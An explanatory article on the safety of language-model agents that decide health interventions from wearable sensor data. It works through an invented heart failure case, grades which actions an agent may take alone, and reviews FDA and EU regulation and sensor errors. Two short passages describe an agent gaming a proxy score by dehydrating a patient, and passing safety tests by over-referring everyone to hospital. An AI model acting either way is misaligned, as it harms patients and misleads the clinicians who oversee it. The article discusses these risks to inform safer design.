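# Safety and reliability of language-model agents that decide on health interventions from body-sensor data

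## What a health agent is and how it reaches a decision

A health agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools, memory and data feeds so that it can repeatedly choose health interventions. An intervention is anything the agent does to affect someone's health, such as reminding them to walk, advising them to call a nurse or changing a drug dose. Deciding to do nothing also counts, because it too can affect the patient's health. The data come mostly from devices that people wear or keep at home, such as watches, scales, blood-pressure cuffs and continuous glucose monitors (worn sensors that estimate blood glucose, typically every five minutes).

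Automated health interventions existed before language models. Engineers have long built insulin pumps that adjust their own dose from glucose readings, and behavioural scientists have built phone apps that time their prompts to a person's day. Language models were first widely used for health through consumer chat. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week were bringing health questions to ChatGPT by July 2026. Once such a system receives continuous body-sensor data, it can begin to decide what to do about a person's health, and its safety then depends on much more than the quality of a single answer.

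### From the bathroom scale to the next weighing

A 72-year-old woman has heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot keep up with the body's needs and fluid collects in the legs and lungs. Every morning she takes furosemide, a diuretic that makes the kidneys shed water. Her scale, watch and blood-pressure cuff at home send their readings to a health agent. The case and its figures are invented, but any system of this kind goes through the same steps.

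On Tuesday the scale reads 78.9 kg, up from 77.3 kg on Saturday. The watch shows a resting heart rate of 82, up from 74, and about half her usual steps. The blood pressure cuff reads 108/66.

Before the model receives these numbers, other software cleans and summarises them. It discards Monday's 91 kg, which was recorded when her husband stepped on the scale, and marks Sunday as missing. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* why this is necessary: devices sample at different and irregular rates, readings vary with the placement of the sensor and the build of the wearer, and gaps are common. Minute-by-minute figures preserve brief events, such as a bout of irregular heartbeat, but are affected by every gap. Daily or weekly figures are more stable when a reading is missing, but they obscure brief events. This patient needs daily figures for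 her weight and minute-by-minute figures for her heart rhythm, because a summary that suits one can hide a problem in the other.

The agent next estimates her state, because nobody has measured the fluid in her body. A gain of 1.6 kg in three days fits fluid retention, but it also fits constipation, heavier clothes or a salty dinner. A statistician would weigh these explanations using odds. Suppose she has a 10% chance of retaining fluid on an ordinary day, and that such a gain is four times as likely if she is retaining fluid as if she is not. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the change in pulse and steps is three times as likely under fluid retention, the odds rise to 12:9, or about 57%. The second multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether she is retaining fluid. They may not be, since a weekend of family meals would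 both raise her weight and cut her steps without any heart trouble. A language model usually doesn't do this calculation. It gives a judgement in words, such as "possible fluid retention", so nobody can check a probability unless the builder requires the model to state one.

The agent then picks an intervention. It can wait a day, ask her to weigh herself again and say whether she is breathless at night, remind her about the tablet, alert the heart failure nurse, or raise the furosemide dose. More furosemide would help if fluid is the cause. If not, it would dehydrate her, and because her blood pressure is already low, she might faint when she stands up. Asking a question takes little effort and improves the estimate, so the agent has to weigh finding out more against treating now.

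An intervention can fail without the agent's log showing it. The patient's phone may be on silent, she may misread the message, or she may have run out of tablets. A log entry marked "sent" shows only that the software sent the message, not what medication she took, if any.

If she takes an extra tablet, Wednesday's weight will reflect the tablet as well as the illness. Engineers call this closed-loop control, which means measuring and acting repeatedly, with each action changing the next measurement. A fall of 1 kg could mean that the dose worked, or that Tuesday's gain came from dinner and would have gone away without the tablet. The agent must decide again before anyone can tell which explanation is right.

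### How this differs from answering a medical question

In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu distinguish ordinary health chatbots, which mainly answer isolated questions, from systems that continually interpret a person's data and propose next steps. A system that also chooses interventions differs even more from a chatbot. Someone who asks a medical question has already selected the facts, and a reviewer can mark the answer right or wrong the same day.

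The difference between making a series of treatment decisions and answering separate questions is clearest when a treatment's effects are delayed. A dose of rapid-acting insulin works for roughly four hours, and a continuous glucose monitor delivers about 48 readings in that time. An agent that treated each high reading separately would dose repeatedly for the same meal, and the combined doses would later push glucose dangerously low. Insulin systems therefore track insulin on board, the estimated amount of earlier doses still acting in the body. Diuretics create the same problem over days. A test made up of separate questions could miss this problem because each answer might look sound by itself.

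Repeated decisions also call for a lower error rate than a single decision would. If an agent makes one decision a day, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of at least one serious error in a year is about 84%. Real errors probably cluster in particular patients, so some people would experience few or none and others far more.

Xie and colleagues point out that patients often adopt and trust these systems outside institutional oversight, before any professional has reviewed the output. A patient who asks a question is at least awake to read the reply. But sensor data keeps arriving while the patient is asleep, and if the agent fails to send a message it should have sent, there is no reply that could look wrong to anyone.

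### The decision as a control problem

Deciding on health interventions from body-sensor data is an example of a standard engineering problem called partially observed control, which involves choosing actions over time for a system whose true condition can't be observed directly.

| Symbol | Name | For the heart failure patient |
|---|---|---|
| sₜ | hidden state at time t | fluid in her body, kidney function, drug still acting |
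| oₜ | observation | weight, pulse, steps, blood pressure, her messages |
| aₜ | action | any intervention, including none |
| hₜ | history | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ |
| r(sₜ, aₜ) | score | time at home without breathlessness, less harm from the drug |

The next state, sₜ₊₁, depends on the current state sₜ, the action aₜ and chance. The observation oₜ depends on sₜ and measurement error. A policy π maps the history hₜ to an action, aₜ = π(hₜ), and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score over the period.

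The policy takes the whole history as input because identical readings can call for different actions. For example, the right response to a weight of 78.9 kg can change after a dose is raised. Language models accept a limited amount of text at a time, so builders usually supply a summary of the history, and anything the summary leaves out cannot affect the decision. Keeping everything also has drawbacks. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, complained that the AI in Google's health app remembers too much and gives users too little control over their data.

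The score depends on the hidden state, so nobody can compute it directly, and builders substitute something they can measure. If they choose "weight within two kilos of target", a policy can score well by dehydrating the patient. Many language-model agents have no numerical score, only a written instruction to keep the patient well, so the model has to decide how to trade off breathlessness against fainting.

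### Explaining, recommending and acting

The control problem is the same whoever carries out the intervention, but agents differ in how much they leave for people to decide before their output affects the patient. An agent can explain the data and leave the conclusion to the reader. It can recommend a step that the patient or a clinician then carries out or refuses. Or it can act without anyone's approval, for example by sending a message or changing a pump's rate.

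These arrangements apply to single interventions more than to whole products. The same software might send reminders by itself but only recommend a change of dose. Risk is a separate matter. Xie and colleagues rate general education, lifestyle coaching and preparation for appointments as lower risk, and medication advice, diagnostic interpretation and guidance on when to seek care as higher risk. They note that one session can cover several of these. A walking reminder that the agent sends by itself may well be safer than a dose recommendation to a patient who follows it without question.

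OpenAI's health product has moved along this scale within a year. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI opened it to a small group of early users as a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). On 23 July, OpenAI launched it to US adults on the web and iOS as Health in ChatGPT, and users no longer had to visit a separate space. More than 70% of the early users' health conversations had taken place outside that space. With permission, ChatGPT can now use the connected data in any conversation, even one about choosing a restaurant.

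The July version connects to Apple Health, to records from supported US hospital systems, and to two companies, One Medical and Function Health. It can compare a laboratory result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment, and relate sleep and activity to a person's routine. Most of this is explanation, but in one of OpenAI's own examples ChatGPT recommends a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, based on recent activity and a missed workout. By default ChatGPT asks before it uses the connected data, though users can grant permanent permission. OpenAI also warns that a medication may stay on the list after the user has stopped taking it. For the woman with heart failure, an outdated furosemide entry would make the estimate inaccurate before any reasoning began.

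The autumn brought a larger change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that the company introduced "dots", always-on agents that pursue a user's goals between conversations, on 29 September and began to let them text their users unprompted on 28 October. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's notes of 19 November extended Health to Android, where it reads data from wearables such as Garmin, Oura and WHOOP through Google's Health Connect. The notes also extended Health to dots, which can use the data for reminders and suggestions. A dot that detects a run of short nights and texts its user about bedtime without being asked is a health agent acting alone, although the intervention is mild. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, still describes the product as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Using Health with dots also requires access to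 both features, which under OpenAI's September terms limits the combination to Pro subscribers in the US.

Google's research prototype gives explanations and recommendations only in reply to a query. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Xu and Heydari, 2025) describes a coordinating program that divides each query among three sub-agents: one writes and runs code to analyse the wearable data, one looks up medical knowledge, and one coaches. Human raters preferred this combination to simpler designs, but Xu and Heydari stress that the prototype is not a product. Bhatia notes that Google's consumer app, which replaced the Fitbit app in 2026, has its own AI Health Coach.

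The systems that set drug doses on their own are still mostly conventional software. Automated insulin pumps can use model predictive control, which forecasts glucose from a mathematical model of the patient and picks the dose with the best forecast. Research teams have let language-model agents dose insulin for simulated patients, and ADVOCATE, a US government programme, aims to develop agents that manage heart disease in real patients.

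### Just-in-time adaptive interventions, and what the language model changes

Behavioural scientists were building simpler agents long before language-model agents. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) uses rules or algorithms to adapt the timing and content of support to a person's current state. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a JITAI. Tailoring variables describe the person or their surroundings, such as heart rate or the weather. Decision rules specify how the support should change with those variables. For example, a rule might be to suggest a walk if the person has been sitting for an hour and it is dry outside.

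The main example is HeartSteps, a phone app that for about a decade has encouraged inactive adults to move. The first version paired the app with a Jawbone wristband. It suggested short walks and breaks from sitting, and it prompted users to plan a longer bout of activity for the next day. Researchers tested it in a six-week microrandomized trial, in which each person was randomly assigned to get a prompt or no prompt at many separate moments. This design lets researchers measure how a prompt affects activity soon afterward and in which circumstances it works.

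For the second version, the team used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from scores given to its actions. The score was the number of steps taken in the 30 minutes after a walking suggestion. The team also switched to Fitbit watches because Jawbone's sensor was no longer available. The new participants were people with hypertension in Seattle, whereas the first group had lived in Michigan. The algorithm also used a measure of app engagement that the first version had not recorded.

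In the third version, the HeartSteps team plans to change the score to measure people's attitudes toward activity, because newer evidence suggests that these attitudes keep people active more than short bouts of activity do. Under the old score, an algorithm could have become excellent at increasing steps within half an hour and still failed to achieve the app's purpose. Health agents have the same problem, and their designers often give the score less thought than the HeartSteps team did.

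A language model can take in information that no designer listed in advance. The heart failure patient can write that she has run out of tablets, or that she is at her sister's and using a different scale. A rule has no variable for either message, and the HeartSteps team had to redesign its system to add a single variable. A language model may not use such information well, however. Xie and colleagues caution that current systems may still handle changes over time poorly and invent facts when the data are noisy or incomplete.

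A language-model agent is harder to predict than a fixed rule or a learning algorithm like the one in HeartSteps. A rule with three tailoring variables at four levels each has 64 cases, and a clinician can read them all in an afternoon. The HeartSteps algorithm learns during use, but it can send only suggestions that its team designed. A language model can produce any text, and a small change in the wording of its input can change the output. The model may also change during use. Gazi and colleagues want designers to change an intervention only between deployments, because unplanned modifications make results hard to reproduce. In July, OpenAI described the health performance of GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. Eleven weeks later, GPT-6 models began to take over ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to the company's release notes. Developers who build on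 a model through a programming interface can usually fix the version for a while, and a clinic that relies on an agent has good reason to insist that they do.

A builder can also give the model a narrower job. The model could read the patient's message about her tablets and set a variable for missed doses, while a rule that her clinic has approved decides what happens next. The model will still misread some messages, but each misreading will give a known variable a wrong value, and the clinic can work out in advance what each wrong value would do.

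## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

A clinic can also decide which actions the agent may take without approval by working out in advance what would happen if each action were wrong. The clinic has to judge each action separately, even when one product performs them all.

### Listing and grading the actions

The builder and the clinic first list everything the agent can do that might affect the patient. They list one extra furosemide tablet and a doubled dose for a week separately because the size of the change matters. The list also includes sending no message and telling the patient that all is well. No list can cover every sentence a language model might write, so the builder lists types of message and requires approval for anything that fits none of them.

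They then grade each action on four criteria. Severity is the harm from the worst plausible error, which excludes freak accidents but includes mistakes that a clinic with several hundred patients could expect within a year. Time until harm runs from the moment the agent acts. Reversibility is whether someone who finds the mistake can still undo its effect. A nurse can correct a message but can't take back a swallowed tablet. Furosemide wears off within hours, but the body takes longer to replace the lost fluid and salts.

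The last criterion is the chance that someone notices the error before it does harm. This depends on the clinic's working hours as much as on the agent. Suppose a nurse reads the agent's log at nine every weekday morning. If the agent raises the furosemide dose at five on Tuesday afternoon, the nurse sees the change 16 hours later, but a change made at the same time on Friday goes unseen for 64 hours. If the new dose is excessive and takes two days to make the patient faint, the nurse would see the Tuesday change before the patient faints, but not the Friday change.

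*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026), by doctors in Australia, sorts tasks into three tiers by the harm an error could do, whether the decision is reversible, and how much clinical judgement the output requires. Drafting a discharge summary falls in the lowest tier and interpreting a guideline in the middle one. Drug dosing and triage fall in the highest, which the authors consider unsuitable for routine use outside governed research or pilots. A task's tier depends on the consequences of an error and does not change when the model improves. The six authors settled the tiers by discussion and present them as untested proposals. Their literature search ended in January 2025, so their account of what models can do is out of date, but their criteria don't depend on it. Intensive care units have staff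 at the bedside day and night, but patients at home usually don't, so the time until harm and the chance that someone notices the error need separate grades.

It is tempting to score each criterion from 1 to 4 and multiply the scores, but a good score can then hide a bad one. An action that might kill (4) and scores 1 on everything else gets a total of 4. So does a trivial mistake (1) that is merely hard to spot (4). A fixed order of checks avoids this:

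1. If the worst plausible error is mild, the agent may act alone.
2. If it is serious, but someone would probably notice and could undo it in time, the agent may act and must tell a clinician at once.
3. If it is serious and would probably go unnoticed or can't be undone, a clinician approves the action first.
4. If waiting for approval would be more dangerous than acting wrongly, the agent acts anyway. Advice to call an ambulance belongs here.

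The table applies these checks to the heart failure patient. The grades are illustrative, and her own clinic might set different ones.

| Action | Worst plausible error | Time until harm | Can someone undo it? | Would someone notice in time? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a walk | She feels faint while out and falls (moderate) | Minutes to hours | Not the fall | Probably; she feels unwell and can stop | Agent alone, on days when her readings are within the clinic's limits |
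| Ask for a repeat weight | Treatment starts a day late (mild) | About a day | Yes | Yes, if a missing reply raises an alert | Agent alone, once |
| Advise her to call the clinic | She needed an ambulance (severe) | Hours | Yes, if someone reaches her early | Probably; the nurse hears her symptoms on the phone | Agent alone, with emergency signs listed in the message |
| Raise the furosemide dose | Dehydration, fainting, kidney damage (serious) | One to three days | Partly; she can stop the extra dose, but recovery takes longer | Not reliably, especially at weekends | Nurse or doctor approves first |
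| Tell her she needs no care | Fluid builds up in her lungs untreated (severe) | Hours to days | Only if someone reviews the advice | Unlikely; she has a reason to stop watching | Nurse or doctor approves first |
| Send nothing | Fluid builds up in her lungs untreated (severe) | Hours to days | Yes, at the next reading | Perhaps; she may feel breathless and call | Agent alone, only while all readings are recent and within limits |

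When advice to call the clinic is wrong, the usual result is an unnecessary phone call. But telling a patient to "call the clinic in the morning" also implies that she is safe overnight. If she needs an ambulance, the message is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires. It still makes sense to let the agent send it without approval, because holding it back would leave her with no advice.

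Reassuring a patient gets a stricter grade than sending her no message, although the worst error is the same, because reassurance can make her less likely to seek help when the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent judges her stable on 1,000 occasions and is wrong on 20. If she hears nothing, she might notice her own breathlessness and call in 12 of those 20 cases, leaving 8 missed. If a message has told her that she needs no care, she might call in only 6, leaving 14 missed, even though the agent's judgement is equally accurate. These figures are invented, but the effect is plausible. A builder who classes all messages as "information" and all dose changes as "treatment" would let the agent reassure her freely.

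An action's grade can depend on the patient's state, as the walking prompt shows. On most days the worst plausible result is that she ignores the notification. On the Tuesday when her blood pressure is 108/66 and the agent suspects fluid retention, the same prompt might lead her to walk when she should rest. The agent's permission to send it therefore depends on her readings.

### The FDA's two axes

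The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering its own grading scheme. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, covers devices that use generative AI, including language models. The FDA stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and changes no policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses.

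One axis of the scheme measures how independently the software acts, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, lists four positions on the first axis. The right-hand column below shows where possible outputs for the heart failure patient would fall.

| Position | What the software does | For the heart failure patient |
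|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information such as a risk score for a future heart problem | "Your weight has risen 1.6 kg since Saturday" |
| Informational, action-directing | Urges a step, such as seeking emergency care | "Call the heart failure nurse today" |
| Action-taking, supervised | Prescribes or starts orders under a clinician's supervision | Changes the furosemide dose after the nurse agrees |
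| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Does the same without supervision | Changes the furosemide dose by itself |

The consequences of an error can matter more than how independently the software acts. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low in risk among the FDA's examples, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or on changing basal insulin (the long-acting background dose) ranks high, even though it only gives the user information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

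A builder can't lower the grade by rewording the output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA regards directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words such as "should" or "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A statement such as "people with your readings usually take a second tablet" would therefore count as more than information. The FDA is also concerned about long conversations that start with general facts and end in instructions. A health agent's messages could shift in the same way over weeks, and a reviewer who reads only one of them might miss it.

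The FDA is considering higher grades for software that patients use themselves, since they may be less able than professionals to tell whether an output is reliable. It may do the same for measurement and signal-processing functions, because users often can't check the result. Software that turns a wrist sensor's signal into a heart rhythm could therefore receive a higher grade than its modest role suggests. For software that decides when to escalate (pass a case to a clinician or an emergency service), the FDA considers the harm from escalating too little, which delays care, and too much, which causes anxiety and unnecessary visits and over time leads people to stop trusting the alerts.

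*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes of the FDA's grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. When software acts more independently, fewer people are in a position to catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely. The first axis therefore largely reflects the chance that someone notices an error in time. The grid has no axis for time until harm or for reversibility. Two autonomous actions with equally severe errors could be placed at the same point even if the nurse had three days to intervene in one case and twenty minutes in the other. A clinic that uses the grid would need to add time until harm and reversibility.

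The FDA also hasn't yet set out what a developer must do for a given position on the grid. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency has not said how much evidence each region would require or how the regions correspond to the existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

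### Testing devices as clinicians are tested

Medical schools test students on a sample of knowledge and skills, then supervise the graduates in practice. The FDA asks whether it could assess generative AI devices the same way, since a device that accepts any text has too many possible inputs to test them all. It calls this a competency-based approach.

Developers would begin with benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of prepared cases without patients. The test would cover the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, because instructions, tools and limits added around a model can change its behaviour. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA proposes, from which developers would choose according to the device's purpose and risk. Several of them correspond closely to the heart failure agent's decisions:

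- how long the software takes to escalate as a case develops, and whether it resists giving too much reassurance
- whether it expresses false confidence when the evidence is disputed or out of date
- whether it can calculate doses from weight and kidney function, convert units and spot implausible values
- whether it gives consistent answers when testers repeat or rephrase a case
- for agents, whether it recognises errors in its tools and stops for human approval before irreversible actions

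Refusing too often also counts as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could pass the safety tests with software that sends every patient to hospital.

Developers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. They could run the device on past patient records, run it in shadow mode (on live data, with its outputs having no effect on care), test it in sessions with trained actors, have clinicians review real cases, or conduct a prospective clinical study. The choice would depend on the risk, and the FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

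DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". This comparison is reasonable for a single question but harder to apply to an agent that decides every day. At the 0.5% rate of serious error from the earlier example, a doctor who sees the patient four times a year has about a 2% chance of making at least one serious error in the year, while an agent making daily decisions has an 84% chance. Equal accuracy per decision could therefore mean far more harm per patient. However, no clinician checks the patient's weight every day, so for some decisions the fair comparison is with no one checking. The exam's pass mark would have to reflect errors and benefits over a period of care as well as scores on individual cases.

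Lenz doubts that the proposal contains much new, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe verification and validation, the tests device makers already perform to show that a product meets its specification and serves its users. Makers derive acceptance criteria from design requirements, and Lenz considers it a more basic gap that the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for software whose output varies. For the heart failure agent, a requirement might be that it never advises waiting when weight has risen by more than a stated amount and the patient reports breathlessness. A tester can check this however the agent words its advice, whereas a requirement that the agent "gives appropriate advice" is too vague to check.

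The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release covers one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because its clients would save money, but its point about versions is sound. However, monitoring finds a harmful error only after it has reached a patient. That may be tolerable for a badly timed walking prompt but is much harder to defend for a dose change. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such an exchange before, in guidance on other devices, but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

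### Support and objections

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model developers, supports a framework with the two axes. It objects that nobody can place a device on them consistently because the line between informing and directing is unclear. It asks the FDA for objective criteria with worked examples. It also warns against sharp boundaries, arguing that if a small change in a product's description led to much heavier obligations, companies would design products to stay just inside the boundary and pay less attention to the risk. The fixed checks in the table above have this problem too, since a clinic can remove the need for approval by calling an error "moderate" instead of "serious".

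The Chamber disagrees with the direction the FDA is considering for software used by patients. It argues that software should not rank as riskier simply because a patient uses it, and that the grade should depend on how the output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. It contrasts a tool that collects points for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The two positions are closer than they look, because the FDA is concerned that patients can't check the output, and that concern applies much less where a clinician will check it first. Most of a health agent's messages reach the patient with no clinician in between, so both approaches would give its dosing advice a high grade.

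The Chamber also rejects the word "competency" because it thinks the term suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer developers to show how well a device performs each clinical task, where it fails, and what they have done about those failures.

The AMA (American Medical Association) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have lobbied the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. Responsibility also matters when a clinic decides which actions the agent may take alone. If a nurse must approve every dose change but can't see how the agent reached it, the nurse may be blamed for an error without having had a real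 chance to prevent it.

Patient advocates want broader rules. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that regulators should oversee chatbots and AI companions more closely, whether or not companies market them for health. At an earlier meeting of an FDA advisory committee, a speaker named Steinbrook proposed placing some generative AI devices in Class III by default. Industry groups have been warier of new rules. In November 2025, the trade association CTA asked the FDA to check first whether existing rules already cover these devices and to avoid requirements that would block new uses.

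Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### Where the law now draws its lines

Current US law regulates software functions according to whether they are medical devices, which depends mainly on their intended use. It doesn't use the two axes. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), the statute treats software as a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. Software that only transcribes a doctor's notes usually falls outside this definition, but if the same software also suggests a treatment, the FDA could regulate that function.

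Wellness products are one group outside active device regulation. The FDA revised its wellness guidance in January 2026, and a commentary on the blog Awesome Capital (2026) describes the conditions a product must meet. Wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or blood oxygen without piercing the skin may qualify if the maker intends the figures only for wellness. The product must not claim to address a disease, replace an authorised device or prompt clinical action, and it must not imitate clinical values unless the maker has validated them. Under these conditions, an agent that reports a resting heart rate and suggests an evening walk could be a wellness product. An agent that tells a heart failure patient to call her nurse about fluid retention would not qualify, because it prompts clinical action for a disease.

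Companies already make use of the freedom these rules give them. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom's over-the-counter glucose sensors have used generative AI to give wearers wellness recommendations since 2024. Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission. General chatbots also remain outside the FDA's oversight. Hall Render nevertheless advises companies to consider the advice their software will realistically give, as well as what the label states.

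Decision support for clinicians is a separate exemption. The software must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. According to the National Law Review, software could lose the exemption under the FDA's 2022 guidance if it recommended a single specific treatment or supported time-critical decisions, and many people considered this narrower than Congress had intended. The FDA updated the guidance in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that both requirements remain part of the test and that the August discussion paper leaves the policy unchanged. An agent might qualify if it sends the nurse a suggested dose with the patient's weights, blood pressure and the relevant protocol,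 but it would not qualify if it sent the dose to the patient, since she isn't a health professional.

A single health agent can contain a wellness function, a decision-support function and a regulated device. These legal categories don't always match the risk. A wellness app that reassures a person with undiagnosed heart failure might do more harm than a regulated device when a nurse reviews every suggestion it makes.

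On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription-only tool that helps patients follow insulin instructions. IntuitionLabs reports that UpDoc's maker calls it the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a language model. The model collects glucose readings, meals and symptoms through conversation. According to Innolitics, a fixed protocol lies behind the conversation, and the FDA did not clear an autonomous language-model doctor. UpDoc therefore follows the division of labour described at the end of the previous section. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that used generative AI. UpDoc's reliance on a fixed protocol may explain why the department does not count it, though the spokesperson's statement did not address the case.

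A company can also reach patients before authorisation. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had included generative AI devices in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). Participants can sell their devices without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use for the FDA to learn from. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Because of the exemption, a product's presence in the pilot is not evidence that the FDA has found it safe and effective.

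European law gives more weight to the consequences of a decision. Under Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Reversibility therefore affects the legal class, though it is not one of the FDA's axes. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires human oversight of AI medical devices that an outside body must assess.

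### Granting autonomy by task or in stages

One view is that the task should determine how much autonomy an agent gets. Devanand and colleagues take this position for intensive care. They assign tasks to tiers according to the consequences of an error, so a better model would still not be allowed to set doses. This rule is easy to explain to a nurse, and a developer can't use a good benchmark score to get around it. But the rule can remain in place after the reasons for it no longer hold. If an agent came to adjust diuretics more safely than an overworked clinic, a permanent ban would harm patients. Devanand and colleagues allow for this by permitting research and controlled pilots in the highest tier.

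The other view is that autonomy should widen as evidence builds up, as it does for a junior doctor. The FDA's comparison with supervised practice suggests this approach, and the ADVOCATE programme for heart disease agents will face the same choice. A clinic could let the agent propose furosemide changes for six months, then let it make small ones alone if the nurses had rejected few of its proposals. The comparison with a junior doctor is limited because supervisors know from long experience which human skills go together, whereas a language model might explain a kidney guideline well and then confuse milligrams with millilitres. The Chamber's objection to "competency" is relevant here, because success at one task may be weak evidence of ability at another.

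Staged autonomy also needs a great deal of evidence. If an agent makes *n* independent decisions without a serious error, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the clinic needs 30,000 decisions without a serious error. With 300 patients each getting one walking prompt a day, it would reach that number in 100 days. If each patient needs a diuretic change about once a month, there are 3,600 changes a year, and reaching 30,000 would take more than eight years. Decisions about the same patient are not fully independent, so the real requirement is larger. A new version of the model may also restart the count, unless the developer can show why the old results still apply.

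These figures are a reason to combine the two views. A clinic can use a task's grade to decide how much evidence it needs before removing an approval step, and evidence from one task should not count towards another. Defining tasks narrowly also helps. Utah's trial with the company Doctronic covers autonomous renewal of prescriptions, a smaller task than choosing a drug or working out a new dose. In the heart failure example, a clinic might first let the agent add a single tablet without approval, on weekdays, for patients with recent blood tests and normal kidney function. The clinic would reach a useful number of cases sooner by pooling results with other clinics that use the same version of the agent under the same rules.

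Advice that no care is needed is the hardest action to hand over to the agent in stages. A nurse accepts or rejects each dose the agent proposes, and the log records the decision. But when the agent reassures a patient and she stays at home, the log looks the same whether she was well or was admitted to another hospital two days later. The clinic couldn't count any of those decisions as correct until it had followed up the people the agent reassured, including those who never called back.

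## Checking the sensor data before the agent uses them

Several of the agent's permissions in the heart failure example require the patient's readings to be recent and within the clinic's limits. A reading can meet both conditions and still be wrong, and the agent may then act alone when it should have asked the nurse. Ordinary software therefore has to check the readings before the language model receives them.

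### How readings go wrong

Some errors come from timing. A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which follows blood glucose with a delay of several minutes. Suppose a man's blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the monitor is ten minutes behind. When it shows 85, the true value is about 65, low enough to need treatment, but an agent acting on the reading of 85 might wait. Data from a watch that has been out of range of its phone also arrives late, sometimes by days.

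A sensor can also drift, meaning its error slowly grows. If a bathroom scale drifts upwards by 0.1 kg a day, it will show a false gain of 1.6 kg after 16 days. That is as large as the gain that suggested fluid retention in the first example, though it takes longer to appear.

Pressure causes a different error at night. When someone lies on a glucose sensor, it squeezes the tissue around it, and the reading can drop sharply while blood glucose stays normal. An agent that acted on the reading would wake the person to eat sugar they didn't need. The reading would recover once they sat up, so the log would make it look as if the sugar had corrected a real low. Sensors can also miss a real low, as happened in one test with a simulated child.

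Watches measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much returns as the blood vessels fill and empty. Arm movement shifts the sensor and also changes how much light returns, so the pulse reading can follow the rhythm of walking instead of the heartbeat. Engineers call this false signal a motion artefact.

Melanin absorbs some of the light that optical sensors use, so their error can vary with skin tone. Oximeters, for example, tend to overestimate blood oxygen more in people with darker skin and can therefore miss dangerously low levels. An average error across all users can hide this. If a sensor is off by 1 percentage point for nine wearers and by 4 for the tenth, its average error is only 1.3.

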